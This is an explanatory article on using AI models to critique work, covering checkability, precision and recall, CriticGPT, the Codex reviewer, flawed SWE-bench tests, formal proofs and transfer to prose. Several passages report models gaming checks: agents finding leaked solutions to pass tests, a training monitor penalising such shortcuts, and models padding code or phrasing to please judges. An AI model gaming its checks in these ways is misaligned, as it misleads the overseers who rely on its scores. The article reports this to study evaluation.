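# AI critique beyond code: how well models find errors where no test can be run

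## What is AI critique, and what can a critique be checked against?

AI critique is the use of an AI model to find and describe faults in work by a person or another model. The model writes comments, for example that a function fails on an empty list or that a sentence misstates its source. Researchers have taken the method furthest on computer code, because they can check some of the comments by running the code. The same models comment just as fluently on prose proofs, scientific papers, legal memos and business plans, but nobody can check those comments by running the work.

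A critic is a model that reads a task and an answer, then describes specific flaws in the answer. At OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to critique summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). They split the work into four tasks: decide whether an answer has any flaw, name one, decide whether a named flaw is real, and rewrite the answer to remove it.

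A judge model gives an answer a score or a verdict, with or without reasons. A model that judges well may still critique poorly. Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers, then picked one using either the model's estimate of whether each was flawed or the severity of the critiques it wrote. For summaries, the estimates led to better choices, and their advantage did not shrink with larger models. The models apparently had relevant knowledge that they did not express in their critiques.

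Reinforcement learning also uses scores. A model produces many outputs, and the training procedure adjusts it towards those that score higher. The score may come from a reward model, which developers train to predict human ratings, or from a fixed program. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the second method, in which the program runs tests or compares the output with a known answer. Training raises the average score, while a penalty keeps the model from moving too far from its starting point. There is no reward model to exploit, but the model can still find wrong outputs that pass the check.

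### Three jobs for a critique

People use critiques to improve an answer, to score it for training, and to help a person judge it. Success at one of these is little evidence of success at the others.

Improvement in a revised answer is weak evidence that the critique was correct. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) found that critiques from weaker models raised stronger models' results on reasoning and alignment tests, and that poor critiques reduced the benefit. In some of its comparisons, good critiques helped even when they were not written for the answer being revised. *Critique-RL* (2025) ran into the same problem in training. Rewarding a critic only when another model's revised answer was right did not produce a good critic, so the method first trains the critic to tell right answers from wrong ones, and then to give useful advice as well.

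A scorer's flaws matter more when its scores are used for training, because the model learns whatever the scorer rewards. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, describes what happens when a system trains against its own automated reviewer. If the reviewer gives higher scores for confident phrasing or a familiar section structure, the system learns to supply them, and agreement rises while correctness stays the same.

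Saunders and colleagues found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had model-written critiques. When a summary was written to mislead, they also found the intended flaw 50% more often. Some of the extra flaws were trivial, and the researchers warned that a misleading critique of a good summary may look just like a good critique of a bad one.

### What can settle a complaint

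Scoring a critic requires ground truth, the correct verdict on the work. Fields differ in checkability, which is how fully, easily and indisputably something other than a reader's opinion can settle a claim. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a 2026 forum post, compares splitting cases into easy and hard to sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens. Ding and colleagues rank checks by whether passing means the claim is true and whether a system can pass without being right. Six sources of ground truth can be ranked from strong to weak on roughly those grounds.

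The strongest check is mechanical, carried out by a computer following fixed rules. Its purest form is the formal proof, written in a language such as Lean, in which a program checks every step. Producing one now takes more machine time than human labour. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude had produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no two positive whole-number cubes, or higher powers, add up to another of the same power. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* puts the effort at 11 days, 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to Anthropic, people wrote one line of Lean, the statement of the goal. A proof checker cannot tell whether such a statement means what mathematicians had in mind. Checkers can also have bugs, and Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last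 Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) documents one in Lean, since patched, that let a bogus proof pass.

Running tests on a program is a less strict mechanical check, because tests cover only the cases someone thought to include. The Qwen Team, which develops the Chinese Qwen models, argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that any test is a stand-in for what the user wanted.

Once someone has done the work of finding the answer to a competition problem, checking other answers against it is trivial, as Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. But the comparison can still go wrong in practice. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) audited widely used programs that match a model's mathematical answers against a key and found that their reliability differed by 41 points, mostly because of how they handled spaces. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judge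 models often fail to follow the reference when it conflicts with what they learned in training. Checking against a key also misses bad reasoning that reaches the right number, and a key is of little use when many different answers would be good.

The next thing a critique can be checked against is a document that anyone can look up, such as a statute, a cited paper or a set of accounts. This takes a search and a careful reading, and it doesn't settle whether the document is right or still current, or whether the passage supports the claim as strongly as the writer says. A model's memory is a poor substitute for looking up the document. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught models invented facts and then trained them on changed versions. The models gave the new answer when asked a direct question, but confirmed both the new version and the old one when asked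 to check a statement.

Checking a critique against expert agreement requires paying several experts and takes weeks. Researchers report inter-rater agreement, which is how often independent graders reach the same verdict, preferably corrected for chance. Experts who agree may share a mistake, and when they disagree there is no verdict to score a critic against. Even for short summaries, the paid raters in the study by Saunders and colleagues agreed only about 75% of the time on which of two critiques was better.

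Checking a critique against a later outcome takes time, sometimes years. Wei's example is a novel diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which takes years to test on a population. Outcomes rank low in this order, though that is open to dispute. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) ranks delayed "field truth" above both judge models and human approval, and Ding and colleagues put physical experiments above written sources. Ranking outcomes highly is reasonable when a controlled trial gives a quick result. But the outcome of a one-off decision comes after the advice was needed, and it seldom shows which assumption caused the failure.

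That leaves the opinion of a reader, either a person or a judge model, which is inexpensive and always available. Judge models are known to be sensitive to the wording of the prompt and the order of the answers, among other weaknesses, according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026). Opinion may also get less reliable as the work gets better. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) compared seven models by how well their explanations helped raters, which were also language models, tell right answers from wrong ones. The most accurate models tended to rank near the bottom because raters had trouble recognizing their wrong answers as wrong.

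Confirming a complaint is also a smaller task than showing that a critic missed nothing. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, gives the example of an equation: substituting a proposed root confirms that root but doesn't show that there are no others. Yin argues that only formally specifiable properties allow a guarantee that nothing was missed, which rules out such a guarantee in fact-checking, medical diagnosis and legal analysis. Yin's case studies are small, but the argument hardly depends on them. Researchers can't tell what share of the errors in a real legal memo a critic found, because nobody knows how many the memo contains. They often plant errors in a work instead, so that they know what the critic should find, at least among the errors they thought to plant.

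### One fault in four documents

Almost any kind of work can contain an unstated assumption. Suppose a function computes a shop's average order value by dividing total sales by the number of orders. Its author assumed there is at least one order. A critic who points this out can prove it in milliseconds by running the function on a day with no orders, which makes it crash.

In a prose proof, the same gap might be a line that divides both sides by *a* − *b* without showing that *a* and *b* differ. A counterexample will reveal the error if the theorem fails when they are equal, but if the theorem is still true, no counterexample exists and someone has to examine the step itself. Translating the proof into Lean would expose the gap, because the rule for cancelling a factor requires a proof that the factor is not zero.

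Suppose a lawyer writes a memo advising an employer that it can enforce a non-compete clause against an engineer who has left. The lawyer assumes that the law of the employer's home state governs the contract. Another lawyer can check this by reading the contract, which may name a different state, and the statutes where the engineer lives, which may override the contract's choice. But if courts have split over the override, reading won't settle the question, and lawyers have to use their own judgement until a court rules.

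Suppose a market-entry plan forecasts a tenth of the market within three years and assumes that the largest existing seller won't change its prices. There is no recorded answer to check these claims against, and people who know the industry may disagree about them. The company can enter the market and see what happens, but if sales disappoint, a price war will be only one of several possible causes. If the company stays out, nobody will find out whether the plan would have worked.

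A critic could make much the same complaint about all four documents. Every document rests on many assumptions, most of them harmless, so a critic can easily list true but useless complaints. The complaint matters only if the assumption is false, or likely enough to be false, and the conclusion depends on it. One test settles this for the function, but people will disagree about it for the market-entry plan.

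### Precision, recall and rare errors

Two measures of a critic's performance are recall, the share of real errors it finds, and precision, the share of its complaints that are correct. A complaint about an error that isn't there is a false alarm, which some papers call a hallucinated problem.

Suppose a report contains 1,000 statements, 50 of which are wrong. A critic that flags 80% of the wrong statements and 10% of the correct ones would flag 40 errors and 95 correct statements. Only 40 of its 135 flags would be correct, so its recall is 80% and its precision is about 30%.

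The critic is not especially bad. It simply has nineteen times as many chances to be wrong about a sound statement as to be right about a faulty one. If *p* is the share of statements that are wrong, *r* the recall and *f* the share of right statements that the critic flags, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

With *r* at 80% and *f* at 10% throughout, everything turns on how common errors are:

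| Wrong statements per 1,000 | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 5 | 4 | about 100 | 4% |

Better recall barely helps, since a critic that caught all 50 errors in the original example would still have a precision of only 34%. To reach 80% precision at the old recall, it would have to cut its false alarms from 95 to 10, or about 1% of the correct statements. A score on a test set where half the examples are wrong is therefore a poor guide to how the critic will do on careful work, where errors are rare.

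Plain accuracy misleads in the other direction. A critic that never flags an error judges 950 of the 1,000 statements correctly, or 95%, while the critic in the example judges 895 correctly. Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score a checker would get by always giving the more common verdict. If one statement in ten is wrong, a checker has to beat 90% to count as useful.

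The time a false alarm wastes depends on what it can be checked against. If a test can dismiss each one in a second, 95 false alarms take about a minute and a half, but a lawyer who needs twenty minutes for each would spend nearly 32 hours on them.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Much of the hope for AI critique rests on the idea that checking is easier than producing. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that producing an answer requires searching a vast space of possibilities, while evaluating one does not. Wei's example is sudoku, which is slow to solve and trivial to check. A critic also needs only one confirmed fault to show that a piece of work is flawed. For example, a reader who couldn't design a bridge can still see that a design ignores wind. The critic loses this second advantage when the question is whether any faults remain.

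Wei also gives examples of tasks that are no easier to check than to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) used 37 models and nine benchmarks to estimate how much more often a model's answer would be right if it kept producing answers until another model approved one. Checking helped most in mathematics, logic puzzles and sudoku. It helped less on factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. Models also tended to approve wrong answers that resembled their own, so they gained least from checking themselves.

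Davidson and colleagues' results on facts seem more encouraging, since their models learned to recognise a fact before they could recall it. The two results are compatible. The gap between recognition and recall appeared when a model had seen a fact too few times to recall it, and in most models it closed with more training. The difficulty of checking also depends on how plausible the wrong answers are. "The capital of France is Banana" is easier to reject than "The capital of France is London", and Lu and colleagues tested their checkers on mistakes that models had actually made.

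Other results directly contradict the assumption. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, found that models were often less accurate at checking than at solving the same tasks. They were better at accepting right answers than at rejecting wrong ones, and they missed small errors in nearly correct solutions. Giving them explicit criteria helped. *Variation in Verification*, presented at the same conference, found that the errors of strong models are harder to detect than those of weak ones. It mostly tested open models of up to 72 billion parameters, which are far behind the best models of late 2026, so the exact scores are out of date. The direction of the results still fits the Qwen Team's June 2026 report that, for coding agents, producing a complex program had become easier than reliably verifying it.

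Researchers use the term "generation-verification gap" in two nearly opposite ways. Davidson and colleagues use it for models that are better at checking than producing. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) uses it for cases where a model produces a correct answer but the available checkers fail to pick it out.

The assumption therefore needs testing field by field, and in some fields there may be no easier question to answer instead. Saunders and colleagues give the example of asking a model how to solve climate change. Judging the answer may raise complex economic questions, and answering those may require predicting the effects of climate change.

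## How do critics of code work, and how much do tests tell them?

OpenAI developed much of the method for training critics on code, where running a program can often show whether a criticism is correct. Its CriticGPT, built from GPT-4 and presented in June 2024, is far behind the models of late 2026. But McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) documented each step of its training in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* and tried leaving some steps out.

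People trained ChatGPT by comparing its answers and picking the better one. OpenAI explained in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that ChatGPT's mistakes were becoming subtler and harder for these people to spot, so it wanted to help them.

### Training a critic on planted bugs

Contractors edited a subtle bug into a short piece of Python that ChatGPT had written, then described the bug as if they had just caught it in a review. In one example, the original function made several separate empty lists. The altered version returned several references to a single list, so an item added to one would appear in all of them. To keep the bugs hard to find, contractors tested each one on an existing critic, and the bug was supposed to go undetected at least once in three attempts. OpenAI didn't enforce this strictly, but the bugs still became noticeably subtler.

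The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code: three from models and the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor rated each one from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it caught the planted bug, whether it missed anything else serious, and whether it contained a fake problem or a nitpick (a trivial complaint). The contractor also rated each critique's quality relative to the others.

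OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these overall ratings, then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Each score is a prediction of a contractor's opinion and doesn't come from running the code, but the planted bug gives contractors a known error to check the critique against.

Reinforcement learning on its own produced a cautious critic, which raised few false alarms but also left out real problems. OpenAI therefore added a search at the point of use. Each of the critic's comments begins by quoting a passage of the code, so the search program can force another comment by making the critic start another quotation. It generates four versions of the first comment and keeps the two that the reward model likes best. It then extends each of those in four ways, again keeps the best two, and continues for four rounds. This produces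 28 candidate critiques, four from the first round and eight from each of the others. The program picks the one with the highest total:

total = reward model's score + *b* × number of passages quoted

The bonus *b* sets how much completeness counts. Suppose the reward model gives 1.0 to a critique with two comments and 0.4 to one with five comments, some of them doubtful. If *b* is 0.1 per comment, the short critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9. If *b* is 0.3, the long one wins by 1.9 to 1.6. Changing *b* therefore adjusts the tradeoff between completeness and false alarms without retraining the critic. OpenAI's standard setting gave about four comments per critique.

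### Why the bugs had to be planted

OpenAI's contractors planted bugs in ChatGPT code before ranking critiques of it, so they knew at least one thing that a good critique must mention. McAleese and colleagues expected several problems with ranking critiques of unaltered ChatGPT code instead. Many ordinary answers contain no serious bug, so a critic can learn little from them. Contractors may also be unable to tell whether an obscure claim in a critique is true, and may not notice an important bug that every critique missed, so style has more influence on their rankings.

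Contractors agreed with each other much more on whether a critique had caught the planted bug than on whether it was complete, nitpicked or made up a problem. When two contractors compared the same pair of critiques of ordinary low-rated code, they often disagreed about which was better. They agreed significantly more when the code had planted bugs.

The researchers also trained critics only on unmodified code, and these did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. They suspect that the contractors' disagreements produced a poor reward model, which trained a poor critic, but they did not test this explanation separately. The evidence for the comparison is weaker than for their main results because GPT-4 did the scoring instead of people.

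A drawback of planting bugs is that people don't make up the same mistakes that models make. The planted bugs were more severe than natural ones and harder to find. A critic trained on planted bugs learns to treat as errors the kinds of mistakes people chose to plant, and CriticGPT learned to leave out several types of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

### What CriticGPT found

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught far more of the bugs planted in code than human reviewers did. The reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' Python experience. They could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to people writing shorter reviews, and secondarily to their limited knowledge of some topics, such as particular Python libraries.

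CriticGPT trained mostly on planted errors, so natural errors are a fairer test. On natural errors, raters preferred its critiques to those written by humans in 63% of comparisons, and to ChatGPT's in the same share. However, earlier raters had noticed every error in this set, so the result can't show how well CriticGPT finds natural errors that people miss, which is what OpenAI most needed it to do.

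People working alone raised the fewest false alarms and nitpicks, and models working alone raised the most, although CriticGPT raised fewer than ChatGPT. People who started from CriticGPT's draft fell in between, and their critiques were much more complete than those of people without help. They mainly filtered the model's comments, keeping some and deleting others, and seldom added their own.

One of CriticGPT's critiques shows the kind of thing they had to filter. A user asked for a function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's version checked whether the file's path began with those characters, and CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would get through. This is easy to confirm, since "/safedir-old" also begins with "/safedir". CriticGPT also objected that the function opened files only for reading, although the user hadn't asked for more.

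In a harder trial, comments from an early version of the critic made no significant difference when contractors had to choose the correct one of two solutions to a competition programming problem. One solution had passed the problem's tests and the other had failed, and the contractors had 20 minutes to choose without running either. The researchers suspect the comments didn't help because they had generated many attempts to get a working solution to each problem but only one critique of each solution. Running the code was far more useful here than a critic's reading of it, since the tests immediately distinguish the two solutions.

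CriticGPT also found faults in answers that contained no code. But even on code, it reviewed only short snippets and commented only on errors that someone could point to in one place.

### A reviewer that can run the code

OpenAI later put into everyday use a critic that can read the whole program and run it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes this critic, which is the code reviewer in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. It reviews pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program, and by October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 a day from outside the company.

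Most earlier automatic reviewers were given only the changed lines and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. Suppose a change makes a function return a price in cents instead of dollars. The changed lines may contain no error, but another file in the program still treats the number as dollars and will now charge customers a hundred times too much. A reviewer given only the change can at best guess that such a file exists, while the Codex reviewer can search for it and run the code to test the result.

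When Trębacz and colleagues gave a GPT-5 model these abilities, the better evidence helped it catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms. The bonus in CriticGPT's search, by contrast, makes critiques more complete but also adds false alarms.

OpenAI chose to give up some recall for higher precision, reasoning that developers will stop using a slow or noisy reviewer, which will then catch no errors at all. Developers can change this balance with written instructions, asking for anything from only the most certain and serious faults to as many findings as possible.

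Authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments; on pull requests that Codex itself had written, the figure was 46%. This rate suggests that the comments matter to people doing real work, but it doesn't measure the reviewer's precision, because an author may ignore a correct comment about a trivial fault or make a harmless change to satisfy a mistaken one. It also doesn't count the bugs the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee.

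The reviewer needed only a small fraction of the computation used to write the code to find a large share of the serious problems that authors had already confirmed. Extra computation mostly reduced false alarms. This supports the idea that checking code takes less computation than writing it, but the test set contained only known problems, so a correct new finding would not have counted in the reviewer's favor. The reviewer also found fewer of the known problems in Codex's code than in human code, and the difference grew when it had less computation.

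### What a comment is worth

Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for deciding whether a comment is worth showing to a developer. If *p* is the probability that the comment is correct, *S* the cost it saves if it is, *V* the cost of verifying it, and *F* the damage a false alarm does, then

value = *p* × *S* − *V* − (1 − *p*) × *F*.

The developer has to pay *V* whether the comment is right or wrong. Suppose a comment has an 80% chance of being right. If it is right, it saves 60 minutes of work, and if it is wrong, it wastes 20 minutes on top of the time spent verifying it. When verifying takes 10 minutes, the value in minutes is

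0.8 × 60 − 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 48 − 10 − 4 = +34.

If verifying takes 50 minutes, the same comment from the same critic is worth

0.8 × 60 − 50 − 0.2 × 20 = 48 − 50 − 4 = −6.

This is what changes when nobody can run a test. The critic is as accurate as before, but its comments now cost more time than they save. Setting the value to zero gives the accuracy a critic needs to break even, which is (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*). With the same invented savings and damage, the required accuracy rises quickly:

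| Minutes to verify a comment | Value at 80% accuracy | Accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +43 | 26% |
| 10 | +34 | 38% |
| 30 | +14 | 63% |
| 50 | −6 | 88% |
| 60 | −16 | 100% |

A critic that is wrong most of the time can still be useful if a test can check each of its comments in a minute. But if checking a comment takes as much time as the comment could save, even a perfect critic saves no time overall.

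Higher stakes can make up for slow checking. If a correct comment would save ten hours, checking the comment that takes 50 minutes to verify saves a net 426 minutes on average. A lawyer might reasonably spend an afternoon checking a criticism that could lose the case.

The formula also overstates the benefit of critiques in fields without tests, because it assumes that spending *V* on a complaint always shows whether it is right. A developer who sees a program crash knows that the complaint was right. But someone who spends 50 minutes checking a doubtful complaint about a business plan may still not know, and then they don't get the saving.

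When a critic scores a model's outputs during training, false alarms waste almost no human time because no person reads the individual complaints. Trębacz and colleagues say that training checks should catch as many errors as possible and can tolerate false alarms. They treat the training checker and the reviewer for developers as separate tools, since a model trained against an over-sensitive checker may start writing overcautious code.

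### Learning from test results

Test results can replace much of the human labour that went into CriticGPT. Hu and Chong (2026), in *SWE-CRITIX*, trained a fairly small critic (30 billion parameters) to read the record of a coding agent's attempt at a task, write an analysis, and then give a verdict on whether the attempt succeeded. The critic first learned to imitate example analyses written by a stronger model. In the main stage of training, it earned +1 if its verdict matched the test results and −1 if it did not.

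Before training, the model approved almost everything and recognised only 51 of 14,704 failed attempts. After training, it recognised 64% of them, and its overall accuracy rose from 57% to 78%. Approving every attempt would have scored 66%, because about two-thirds of them had succeeded.

This reward also doesn't depend on whether the written analysis is correct. A critic that rejects a faulty program because of an imaginary bug gets the same +1 as one that finds the real bug. Hu and Chong leave examining the analyses to future work. Test results are therefore good for training a judge but much less useful for training a critic, because a failed test shows that something is wrong without showing what. CriticGPT's contractors provided that information by writing down the bug.

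### Code that passes its tests

Hu and Chong treated the tests as ground truth, but bad code can pass tests. The best evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, long a standard benchmark for coding agents. It has 500 problems from 12 real Python projects. For each problem, a model gets a description of a bug or missing feature and the project's code as it was before the fix. The model's fix counts as correct if it passes the tests that came with the original human fix and doesn't break anything that worked before.

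In results from March 2026, four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts, and these four did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed. Many of their objections were to style and code quality, but some patches broke another part of the program or failed to fix the reported problem.

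The maintainers' judgement was noisy too. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. The study therefore divided each AI model's approval rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% counted as 50% of the human level. Even after this correction, the approval rate was on average 24 percentage points lower than the test score.

The maintainers objected to some of the passing patches because of plain bugs, and a critic trained on the test results would have learned to approve those patches. But the gap doesn't mean that half of the passing patches were useless. The models couldn't respond to the maintainers' comments, as a human contributor would, and the maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks. The newest model in the study also dated from late 2025.

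### Tests that fail good code

Tests can also reject correct work. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six experienced engineers examined each of 138 problems from the benchmark. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the problems.

In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One problem was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, the labels that state what kind of value a variable holds. The tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the description, so any solution that used a different name failed even if it worked.

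In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description had not asked for. In one case, the human fix corrected three separate faults in a mathematical function. The description covered only one, but the tests covered all three, so models often repaired the fault they had been told about and still failed.

The 59.4% applies only to these 138 problems, which OpenAI chose because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Flawed problems are likely to be among those. Even so, the flawed problems found number about 82, or 16% of the full 500. As models get better, flawed problems make up a growing share of the remaining failures.

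OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training, and recommended switching to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, while others check so little that an incomplete fix can pass.

AI critics helped with this second audit. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, and AI agents then investigated those by reading the code, running the tests and studying failed attempts. A researcher made the final decisions, marking 200 tasks as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and marked 249 as broken. The largest difference was over tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Missing tests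 are harder to notice than bad ones, for the same reason that showing a critic has found every error is harder than confirming one complaint.

### Checks that a model learns to get around

Bad tests do more harm in training than in a benchmark. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team argues that no fixed check stays reliable as the model being trained gets stronger. A check should be scalable, faithful to what the user wants, and hard to game, but the team argues that most checks have only two of these qualities. Tests are scalable and fairly hard to game, but they cover little of what the user wants. Judge models are scalable and can assess more of what the user wants, but a strong model learns to game them. Expert reviewers are faithful and hard to game, but there are too few of them.

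In its experiments with coding agents, the team removed later changes from the projects' histories so that an agent could not look up the real fix there, and cut off internet access for tasks that didn't need it. In about 4% of attempts, the agent still found material containing the solution. Of those attempts, 72% passed the tests, compared with 60% overall.

The Qwen Team then added a monitor that read the agent's commands and penalised suspicious ones during training. A reviewing agent regularly looked through recent attempts for new tricks to add to the monitor's list. The team compared models that had trained with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-bench:

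| Average result | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests with no detected shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests using a detected shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The model trained with the monitor had a lower total pass rate on the tests, even though it solved many more problems honestly. However, the same monitor also counted the shortcuts, so the table can't show whether the model learned any shortcuts that the monitor misses.

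Tests are even less complete for websites, where the code may run perfectly and still produce an ugly or confusing page. The Qwen Team gave judge models a detailed checklist for scoring web pages from eight models. The judges ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, but agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. Such a judge can be good enough to rank models and still give poor feedback on a particular page. When the team trained a model using judges that looked only at code and screenshots, the model learned to raise its scores by writing longer code. Using a judge that clicked through the page in a real browser avoided this and gave better results.

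The Qwen Team's experiments support its advice to keep updating checks during training. They cover one company's models and a few kinds of task, so they don't establish its broader claim that every fixed check must eventually fail. A sound proof checker is a fixed check, and even a stronger model can't make it accept a false theorem.

### Finding bugs by reading and by running

Tests also work only if a computer can recognise a failure. A crash is easy to recognise, but an online shop that lets customers use the same discount code twice may run without any error. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers bugs like this, which break an unwritten rule about how a program should behave and which automated tools rarely detect. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest methods worked best.

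*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two tools that Google uses to find security flaws in the part of its Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. One is a fuzzer, which generates huge numbers of test programs and watches for failures. The other, BigSleep, uses a language model to look for bugs. Over six months, BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer found 37, with an overlap of 25%. Groß thinks this method understates the overlap, and separate experiments put it at about 60%. Either way, each tool found a substantial number of flaws that the other could not, so running code is still necessary even when a model reads it well.

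### What a proof adds

A test shows that a program worked on the inputs someone tried. Formal verification proves that the program has some property for every input of a given kind. An eight-byte input has about 18 quintillion possible values, too many to test one by one, but a proof can cover them all.

Such proofs used to take years of expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presented proofs that Claude had written about 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software, and the proofs ran to 180 million lines. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

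A fuzz test feeds data into a library and checks for crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that a project turned existing fuzz tests into theorems, and that Claude proved 239 of these test programs would finish normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The guarantee is for a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

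Such a proof is much stronger than any amount of fuzzing, but only for the property that Claude proved. A function that always reports a shop's average order value as zero will never crash, so one could prove it crash-free even though its output is wrong. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that people should say which properties of software have been proved instead of calling it "formally verified". People still have to review the definitions and the model of the machine, and an error in either can make the proof worthless.

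*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) gives an example of what a proof can leave out. An AI-written Lean program for compressing data came with a proof that any file under a gigabyte would be unchanged after being compressed and decompressed. Claude then helped run the program more than 105 million times on test inputs. These tests found no memory errors in the program's own code, but they did find two bugs in places the proofs did not cover, including one in the supporting software that Lean programs need to run.

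Ordinary testing can help check the model behind a proof. In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), AI agents translated parts of CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean. A proof about the translation is useful only if the translation behaves like the original, so the agents compared the two on tens of thousands of inputs before attempting any proofs. A second agent then reviewed each function. The work produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

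Writing a formal description is a good way to find bugs because it forces the writer to decide what should happen in every odd case. Having to make those decisions also makes the description the hard part. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at a company that verifies software, say that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck is deciding what to prove and under which assumptions. Keles thinks this gets harder the closer software comes to its users, and compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can specify precisely what an engine should do, but whether a seat is good depends partly on what the driver likes.

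## Does skill in critique carry over from code to other work?

OpenAI trained CriticGPT mostly on short pieces of Python but wanted a method that would also work on long, open-ended answers that no program can check. As a first trial, McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on a large set of ordinary ChatGPT training answers, most of them unrelated to code. A human rater had already called each answer "flawless".

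When CriticGPT raised a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

### Reading the 24% figure

The 24% covers only the "flawless" answers in which CriticGPT raised a problem, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general, so the two figures don't show that the critic made people four times as good at finding errors. Suppose the critic raised a problem in 200 of 1,000 "flawless" answers. Contractors would downgrade 48 of those 200, whereas a second reading of all 1,000 without critiques would lead to about 60 downgrades but require five times as much reading. If the critic raised a problem in 500 answers, contractors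 would downgrade 120, twice as many as in the second reading.

Contractors also saw the critique when they made their decisions. McAleese and colleagues warn that made-up bugs can mislead people into mistakes, and a convincing complaint about a sound answer could likewise lower its rating. To separate this influence from CriticGPT's ability to find bad answers, a third group of contractors could have rated the flagged answers without seeing the critiques. If that group had also downgraded 24%, CriticGPT would be good at picking out bad answers. If it had downgraded only 6%, the difference would come from the critiques, and it would remain unclear whether they had informed or misled the contractors.

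Nobody reviewed the answers in which CriticGPT found nothing, so the experiment can't be used to estimate what share of the errors it found. The 24% figure also covers code and other tasks together, and the rate for prose alone could be lower.

As a test of transfer, the experiment's main weakness is that it didn't compare CriticGPT with the same model before its training on planted bugs. GPT-4 could presumably critique an essay without that training. Two years earlier, Saunders and colleagues had found that InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model with no special training in critique, wrote surprisingly helpful critiques of summaries. CriticGPT's reward model had also trained on ordinary ChatGPT comparisons, not just critiques of code. So a critic trained mostly on code can be useful on other work, but the training on code may not be the reason.

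### Critics trained on summaries

Saunders and colleagues trained their critics on prose from the start, using human-written critiques of summaries. To test the best critic, they asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, and others also saw eight critiques from the model, which they could use, edit or ignore. People who saw the critiques found flaws in 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54% for those who worked alone, and took little extra time.

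The deliberately misleading summaries are a better check because the person who wrote each one knew what was wrong with it. Readers found the intended flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with critiques. The writers also judged whether the readers' complaints were valid, and accepted 73% of those made without critiques and 71% of those made with them. The critiques therefore didn't noticeably increase the share of false complaints, whereas the CriticGPT experiment leaves that possibility open.

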